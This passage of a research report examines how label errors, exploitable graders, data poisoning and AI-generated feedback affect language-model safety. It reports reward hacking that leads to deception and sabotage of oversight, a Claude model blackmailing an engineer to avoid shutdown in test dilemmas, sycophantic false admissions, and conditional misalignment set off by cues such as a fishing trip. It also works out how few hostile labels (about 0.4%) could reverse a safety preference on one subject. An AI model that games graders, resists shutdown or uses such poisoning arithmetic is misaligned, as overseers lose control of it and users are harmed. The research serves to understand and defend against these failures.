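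When the models were instructed to format their answers as a piece of Python text, as in the insecure examples, misalignment rates with 20% insecure code rose to 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1. Some misalignment remained even when only 5% of the training examples were insecure. So there is no single safe share of bad data, and a model that passes the usual test questions may fail on ones that resemble the bad examples.

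The topic of a question can also be a cue that triggers misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but when a user mentioned feeling bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

Labelling errors often cluster, which is a worry for safety. One vendor might supply all the legal tasks in a recognisable format and make the same mistake in many of them. A model trained on those tasks could then learn to behave badly mainly on prompts in that format. This is an inference from experiments in which a model wrote the answers and nearly every bad example was deliberately harmful. Wang and colleagues found that training on human-written data caused broad misalignment only when the resulting model was slightly incoherent or the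 original model was already slightly misaligned. An honest specialist's occasional mistake is probably much less dangerous than thousands of answers that are wrong in the same way.

### Graders that a model can exploit

In a reinforcement learning environment, the faulty label may be the grader, like the one that accepted any bicarbonate order. A model can exploit such a fault to earn a high score without doing the task properly, which is called reward hacking. Because the exploit is rewarded, the model learns it without any annotator having to demonstrate it.

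Wang and colleagues studied an extreme case, in which a grader rewarded incorrect answers and penalised correct ones. After this training, OpenAI's o3-mini became misaligned on unrelated questions, and the effect was stronger in a version of the model without safety training. The reward was only a number, which contains far less information than a written bad answer. In its reasoning, the model sometimes described itself as a different character, such as a "bad boy".

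Exploiting real coding tasks had a narrower effect. Wang and colleagues found more deception and sabotage of human oversight, but no broad misalignment. A November 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found broader effects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites it as a case of emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production training, the kind a company uses for its own models. The results may differ because of the models, the tasks or the exploits. Neither result shows how often a faulty grader leads to worse behaviour elsewhere.

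MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried telling the model during training that reward hacking was allowed, a method called inoculation prompting. The idea is that a model which exploits a grader with permission needn't learn to see itself as dishonest. Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic has used the method in production. In their own smaller experiments, it removed misalignment on ordinary questions, but instructions that resembled the inoculation prompt could bring it back, and sometimes even an instruction with the opposite meaning did. Training on examples that included reasoning, or that the model had written itself, made the misalignment less likely to return but didn't fully prevent it.

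Repairing the grader avoids these complications, at least for known faults. Checks that expose unfair tests in a benchmark are therefore also useful in training.

### Deliberate corruption

Sabotage by one annotator in ten only makes labels less informative, as in the earlier example, but a larger hostile group can reverse the preference that the reward model learns. Suppose honest annotators choose the safer answer 85% of the time and hostile ones always choose the other. If hostile annotators supply a share s of the labels, the safer answer wins a share

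0.85(1 - s)

of the comparisons. This falls below one half when s is greater than about 41%.

Few attackers could supply 41% of a large dataset, but an attacker who targets one subject may need far fewer labels. If 1,000 of 100,000 comparisons concern drug doses, 412 labels from an attacker, or 0.4% of the dataset, would be enough to reverse the preference on that subject. This probably understates the number needed, because it assumes that the reward model learns about doses only from those 1,000 comparisons.

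Expert labelling makes this concentration more likely, because a project may have only a few people who can judge a specialised subject. A vendor can reduce the risk by limiting each annotator's share of the labels in any one subject, and by having someone unconnected with the annotator review a random sample of their work.

For written examples, the results from *Conditional misalignment* suggest that an attacker who wants the model to misbehave only in certain contexts may need to corrupt only a small share of them. Nobody was attacking the model in those experiments, but a bad example has the same effect on training whether or not someone planted it. The smallest share of insecure code that Dubiński and colleagues highlight is 5%, and other behaviours or larger models may need more or less. That is 5% of the examples in a short additional round of training. An attacker who controlled 5%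 of one vendor's work would control a much smaller share of a developer's whole training set.

### Errors that do little harm, and incomplete repairs

Many wrong labels have little effect on safety. Random errors don't reverse a clear preference, and in the experiments described earlier, models trained on comparisons with many flipped labels kept much of their improvement. But those experiments mostly measured general quality, and safety training has to compete with other rewards.

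Suppose annotators prefer a refusal to a harmful but helpful answer 95% of the time. A reward model fitted to their labels scores the refusal higher by ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. If random mistakes flip 10% of the labels, only 86% favour the refusal, and its lead falls to 1.82. That lead is still enough on its own, but if another reward adds 2 to the harmful answer's score for helpfulness, the harmful answer gets the higher total only with the noisy labels. OpenAI's account of GPT-4o describes a similar shift in balance, caused by new rewards rather than random mistakes.

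Later training can also repair a lot of damage. Wang and colleagues retrained a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, and about 200 good examples were enough to suppress the misalignment completely on their tests. This is encouraging because developers normally train on far more good examples than that.

Dubiński and colleagues tried a similar repair with up to 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. Their models could pass the standard questions but still misbehave when a prompt contained cues from the insecure code. The two results are compatible because the first set of tests did not include those cues. MacDiarmid and colleagues likewise found misalignment that depended on context after further training with human feedback.

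Safety training on clean comparisons has a related weakness. The LLaMA model that Kumar and colleagues trained on filtered pairs still produced harmful answers in 42% of cases when an attacker forced its answer to start with the opening words of a harmful one. Presenting the same pairs from easy to hard, and updating the model's reference point between stages, reduced this to 29%.

A developer that discovers a bad batch should test the repaired model on prompts with the same format and subjects as the batch. It can do this only if it recorded which vendor and project each label came from. It should also remove the bad examples and retrain if it can afford to, since adding good ones may only hide the problem.

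### What is known about models in use

Most evidence from commercial models is about their behaviour, because developers rarely publish the labels used to train them. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions. All five were trained on human feedback, as was nearly every other assistant at the time, so there was no obvious group to compare them with.

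Sycophancy can also come from sources other than labels. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with and without a user profile placed just before the question. The profile raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points, with no change in training. Adding a memory feature could therefore make a company's assistant more sycophantic, even if its training labels were flawless.

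There is some evidence that uneven training data affects the most advanced models. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Murray and colleagues, which found unintended behaviours in frontier models and attributed them to differences in format and style between parts of the training data. That study did not examine emergent misalignment, but it makes it more plausible that a model could link bad behaviour to one vendor's format.

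Developers could directly test how labels affect a model's behaviour. OpenAI could retrain the April 2025 version of GPT-4o without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, keep everything else the same, and compare how often the two versions endorse a user's false belief. Repeating this for each of the other changes would show whether the ratings alone caused the problem or several changes combined to cause it.

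## What happens when AI systems do part of the labelling

Language models supplied many of the labels in the experiments above. Developers also use such labels, called AI feedback, in commercial training, mainly because they cost less than human labels. A sample budget in *Skywork-Reward-V2* assumes $0.50 for a careful human comparison and $0.05 for one from language models. People may still write principles, settle hard cases or draft rubrics instead of labelling every item.

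### Written principles and reasons

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to be harmless without any human labels for harm. People wrote a short list of principles. The model answered harmful requests, criticised each answer against one of the principles and rewrote it. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model compared pairs of answers against the principles, and its choices replaced human preference comparisons about harm. People still supplied comparisons about helpfulness.

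Anthropic's early constitution consisted of explicit principles and guardrails, according to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026). The January 2026 version, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), instead describes in detail the values and behaviour Anthropic wants, and relies more on the model's judgement.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explaining good behaviour works better than only demonstrating it. Claude models had sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well, and its rate of bad behaviour on three tests fell from 22% to 15%. They then generated new answers with an added instruction to think carefully about ethics and rules,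 and removed the instruction before training. In these answers the AI also discussed its reasons for behaving well, and training on them reduced the rate to about 3%. The results were similar when every dataset had 8,000 conversations.

In another dataset, the user faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice. Three million tokens of this data worked about as well as 85 million tokens of the original kind, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. Claude wrote the advice, then rewrote it using the relevant part of the constitution. Without the rewriting, the rate of bad behaviour was 19% instead of about 1%.

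This is good evidence that a developer can sometimes achieve more by writing down its reasons than by collecting examples of the right choice. It is weaker evidence about human labels, because models wrote the examples in all of these datasets. The rewritten answers may also have been better in ways other than their reasoning. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that the method would stop a model from learning to exploit a faulty grader.

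### Sending hard cases to people

Developers can also have a model label everything and ask people to check the cases that are hard for the model. In *RLTHF* (2025), a general-purpose model labels the data first. The researchers train a reward model on those labels and use its scores to find the labels most likely to be wrong, which people then correct. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes a system for an online shopping business that chooses between a quick answer from a model, a slower one with reasoning, and a human reviewer.

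Suppose a model labels 1,000 items and gets 100 wrong. If 70 of those mistakes are among the 200 items where the model's confidence is lowest, reviewers who check those 200 items can raise accuracy from 90% to 97% by correcting the mistakes. But if the model's confidence is unrelated to whether its labels are correct, the 200 items will contain only about 20 mistakes, and correcting them will raise accuracy to 92%.

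Models can be bad at spotting their own mistakes. In *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), a model that criticised its own mathematics flagged 4% of its answers as wrong when 27% were. Even if every flag had been correct, reviewers who checked only the flagged answers would have left 23% of all answers wrong. Rewarding the model for accurate criticism helped a lot. *ACT as Human* (2025) got better results when a different model did the criticising. Whatever the method, a developer should also have people check a random sample of the unflagged items to estimate how many mistakes got through.

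### How Skywork used a small number of human labels

The Skywork researchers gathered 40 million preference comparisons from public sources and tried to separate the good labels from the bad. More than 99% of the comparisons contained text written by models.

The first stage covered about a million comparisons in eight rounds. People checked some of them to produce "gold" labels, while language models labelled many more. The researchers trained a reward model on the language models' labels and tested it on the gold ones. For each comparison that it judged wrongly or with low confidence, they found up to eight similar ones in the unchecked pool. Several language models then voted on the labels for these, with similar human-labelled comparisons as examples.

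No people took part in the second stage. The researchers trained another reward model on the gold labels alone. They kept an existing label if this model agreed with it and either the language models or the best reward model from the first stage did too. The two stages produced 26 million curated comparisons. The final reward model improved further when the researchers added discarded comparisons with their labels reversed, which suggests that many of the original labels were wrong.

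The researchers report only that people fully verified fewer than 500,000 comparisons. The true number is probably closer to 100,000, because the team produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, which comes to 78,000 to 117,000. At the reported $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, the labels would have cost $8,000 to $82,000, not counting the researchers' own unpaid labelling. By this estimate, the curated set has more than 200 comparisons for every human label.

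In an earlier version of the project, adding 12 million uncurated comparisons to the starting set gave almost no improvement. Curated comparisons kept raising the average score on tests of reward models, with the largest gains in the second stage. After eight rounds of the first stage, the average was 72.2 with the original labels, 74.5 when models filtered and corrected the same data without human guidance, and 83.0 with human-guided filtering and correction.

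A human label can therefore be far more useful than its share of the data suggests if the developer uses it to check other labels. A gold label would have made no visible difference as one more training example among 26 million, but each one helped to test the reward model, find its weak spots, guide the language models and train the filter for millions of other comparisons.

But annotators may add little without help. Unlike the contractors who use chatbots against the rules, Skywork's annotators were allowed to use them, but had to look up factual claims and make the final decision themselves. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, their work raised the average score by 0.4 points. Adding an AI-written guide to each comparison raised the gain to 1.1 points, and adding search engines and AI assistants raised it to 3.2. The annotators used a different set of comparisons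 each time, and the scores for these sets differed by up to 0.6 points before the annotators' work, so the gain of 0.4 could be due to chance.

Stronger models might also need less human guidance, but the researchers couldn't afford to run the newest reasoning models on the whole pool. The combined vote of all the language models in the project averaged 86.0 on seven tests, about the same as Skywork's main reward model.

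### AI critics and model-applied rubrics

An AI critic points out possible errors but leaves the label to a person. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained one, CriticGPT, to find bugs in code written by ChatGPT. Annotators created training examples by inserting bugs into programs and describing them. People preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human reviewers' critiques 63% of the time when the bugs were ChatGPT's own mistakes. CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with it found about as many real bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones.

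Later work extends this to other subjects. *DeepCritic* (2025) predicts that human feedback will become too expensive and difficult as models improve, so it trains a critic to check mathematical solutions step by step. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) provides solutions with known errors for testing such critics.

Having a model apply an expert's rubric saves the expert a lot of time. Applying a rubric with 29 criteria to 64 attempts at one task requires 1,856 judgements, which would take a lawyer about 31 hours at a minute each.

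To find out whether a model is applying a rubric well, the developer needs expert labels that don't depend on that rubric. If the experts worked from the rubric, a mistake in it could affect their labels and the model's in the same way. For *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026), three safety specialists checked rubrics for gaps, contradictions and unclear boundaries between harmful and permitted behaviour. They also labelled the answers without seeing the rubric or the AI judge's verdict. All three agreed on 97.88% of answers before any discussion.

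Models can write rubrics too, but they tend to add unnecessary criteria. Liu and colleagues found that deleting criteria from model-written rubrics changed a reward model's accuracy by at most 0.42 percentage points. Their own method kept a rubric only if a judge using it chose the answer already marked as better, so the method still needs preference comparisons from another source.

Switching to a different kind of AI judge may not prevent many errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with a cheaper, faster kind of model built for decisions such as whether an answer meets a rubric. The language models made nearly all of the same errors that this model made with high confidence, even when the researchers had them reason for longer. Both kinds may have applied the rubrics too literally or learned the same habits in training, but the researchers couldn't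 tell which from the data.

### Why three agreeing models may be worth little more than one

Suppose three models each mislabel 10% of items. If their mistakes are independent, all three will be wrong together on one item in 1,000, and a unanimous label will be wrong about 0.1% of the time. Now suppose they share a misconception that affects 4% of items, and make independent mistakes on 6.25% of the rest. Each model still mislabels 10% of items, but unanimous labels are now wrong 4.8% of the time. A majority vote is wrong on 5.1% of items, compared with 2.8% when all the mistakes were independent. Adding more models with the same misconception can't bring the majority vote's error rate below 4%.

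Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this overlap in nine models from seven families. They answered 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula converts the number of models, k, and their average correlation, φ, into an equivalent number of independent votes:

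effective votes = k/(1 + (k - 1)φ)

Three models are worth about 1.7 independent votes, nine are worth about 2.2, and an unlimited number would be worth only 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

Some of these errors may be reasonable answers, since Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagree. But even on preference comparisons with clear right answers, the nine models together were worth only about two votes. Kohli roughly estimates that groups of human annotators are worth four to six votes.

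A vote among models can do worse than one good model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of Colombian legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option. The Dawid-Skene algorithm, which assumes that mistakes are independent, did slightly worse than a plain majority vote in Kohli's main experiment. Finding the best model requires some questions with known answers, which usually means human labels.

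Mixing models from different developers helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If each accepts a share p of false claims and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept a share

p² + ρp(1 - p)

Suppose two models each accept 10% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 1% of false claims. The researchers measured a correlation of 0.36 within model families, which would raise that figure to 4.2%, and 0.26 across families, which would raise it to 3.3%. These correlations come from one method of reading the models' internal activity. With that method, mixing families reduced the actual rate from 9.8% to 8.9%, but with another method, mixing increased it from 8.4% to 8.9%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025)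 also reports that more accurate models share more of their errors, so better models may not solve the problem.

Errors that the labelling model shares with the model being trained are especially harmful. If both would recommend the full 780 milliequivalents of bicarbonate for the acidotic patient, the labelling model marks the dangerous answer as correct and training reinforces it. A doctor also makes mistakes, but is less likely to make the same ones.

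A developer can catch some shared errors without human labels. Gorbett and colleagues ask models about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is larger than 72 and whether it is smaller. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them. But the check can't catch two models that both accept that 61 is larger and reject that it is smaller, because their wrong answers are as consistent as correct ones would be.

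### How closely AI labels match expert labels on safety

AI and human labels agree most where the rules are detailed. Jamil and Schmitt (2026), in *TAF-MED*, collected chatbots' answers to users who described a serious illness and planned to treat it themselves. GPT-4o labelled 12,000 answers as safe, unsafe or in between, using written rules about what counts as helping with such a plan. Two physicians labelled 1,200 of these answers without seeing GPT-4o's labels, then settled their disagreements. GPT-4o's labels matched the physicians' final labels 94.3% of the time (kappa 0.90). At that rate, about 680 of the 12,000 labels would be wrong.

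In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026), three models judged replies to users with symptoms of psychosis. Their agreement with the human labels, measured by kappa, was 0.56, 0.68 and 0.75. Their majority vote scored 0.74, no better than the best model alone. The vote agreed closely with the human labels on whether a reply failed to suggest professional help (0.97), but poorly on whether it embellished a delusion (0.34). Clinicians helped write the criteria, but the two people who applied them had no clinical training, so the study doesn't directly measure agreement with experts.

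In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a model and two specialists agreed on 78% to 87% of judgements about harmful counselling, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39, which implies that they would have agreed on roughly two-thirds to four-fifths of the items by chance. *IndicSafe* (2026), which covers South Asian languages, reports a kappa between GPT-4o and human annotators of 0.71 for harmful instructions but 0.56 for ambiguous prompts. A clearer policy might resolve some of these disagreements, as with the AI annotators that disagreed about safety in earlier experiments.

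The choice of AI judge can change a study's result. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) describes 46 clinical answers that the main AI judge called unsafe and Claude Sonnet called safe. Two physicians agreed with Sonnet on all 46. Expert labels need checking too. The researchers had discarded the labels of a third physician, who had marked 87.8% of the answers in this set unsafe, compared with 5.8% in an earlier set, and had given nearly identical explanations for 79 of 90 items.

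### When the work is too hard for the annotator

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., OpenAI, 2023) used weak models to imitate people supervising a model more capable than themselves. The researchers trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, then compared it with a GPT-4 trained on correct labels. For example, if the weak model scored 60%, the GPT-4 trained on its labels scored 72%, and the GPT-4 trained on correct labels scored 80%, the weak labels would have recovered 12 points of the 20-point gap, or 60%.

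On language tasks, GPT-4 recovered nearly 80% of the performance gap when training encouraged it to trust its own confident answers over GPT-2's labels. With ordinary training, it recovered only about 10% when predicting preferences between ChatGPT's answers, a serious weakness because reward models do exactly this task. A strong model may also copy real annotators' mistakes more easily than GPT-2's. Gorbett and colleagues cite later work in which weak supervision became less effective when the two models behaved more alike.

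Experiments suggest that people can judge answers they can't fully check themselves if someone better informed helps them. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues asked people questions about stories they couldn't read in full. People answered correctly 84% of the time after a debate between two people who had read the story, and 74% of the time after a single informant argued for one answer, which was wrong in half the cases. The informants were all human, so AI debaters might help less or mislead more.

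Experts can also make an AI system's answers worse. In 2023, McDuff and colleagues gave 20 doctors difficult published cases and asked for up to ten possible diagnoses. Doctors using a specialised language model listed the correct diagnosis 51.7% of the time, compared with 44.4% for doctors using a search engine. The model alone listed it 59.1% of the time, presumably because doctors sometimes rejected its correct suggestions. If experts' final labels are less accurate than the model's, the developer is paying for work that adds errors, and it can detect this only if it has cases with confirmed outcomes, such as a diagnosis that later tests established.

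In Skywork's data, combining people and language models worked better than using either alone. On questions with objective answers, annotators without AI tools matched 81% of the gold labels, language models alone matched 75%, and language models guided by human examples matched 93%. However, AI-assisted annotators had produced the gold labels, so the comparison favours methods that combine people and models.

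### Will demand for human labels rise or fall?

Vendors such as Mercor expect demand to keep growing as models become more capable, and their revenue has grown enormously since AI feedback became common. So far, cheap machine labels have evidently not stopped developers from spending more on people. Developers still have a reason to use human labellers because models can share errors, so one may not catch what another missed. The savings from machine labels are also limited when developers evaluate their best models. A 2025 proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, cited by Kohli, shows that if the AI judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can cut the number of trusted labels needed by more than half.

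The opposite forecast is that models will take over most of the remaining work, and that reinforcement learning environments will replace human feedback on some tasks. Skywork used perhaps one human label for every 200 or more curated comparisons, and Anthropic improved Claude's behaviour with model-written examples. *RLTHF* reports matching the quality of full human annotation with a small part of the effort. Paying experts to correct models also makes less sense as the models overtake them at a task.

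Both forecasts could be right for a while, because one is mainly about spending and the other about the number of labels. If models take over nine-tenths of the labels and the price of each remaining one rises from $1 to $20, spending on people doubles. The evidence for a decline is strongest for routine comparisons and answers that a computer can check, and weakest for new professional tasks where models make the same mistakes as each other but experts can still recognise them. Vendors' revenue growth supports their forecast only while experts can still do this, and nobody knows how soon that will end in law or medicine.

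On questions about what people want, a model may learn to predict how psychiatrists or patients would judge an answer, but a developer still has to ask some of them to check the model's predictions.
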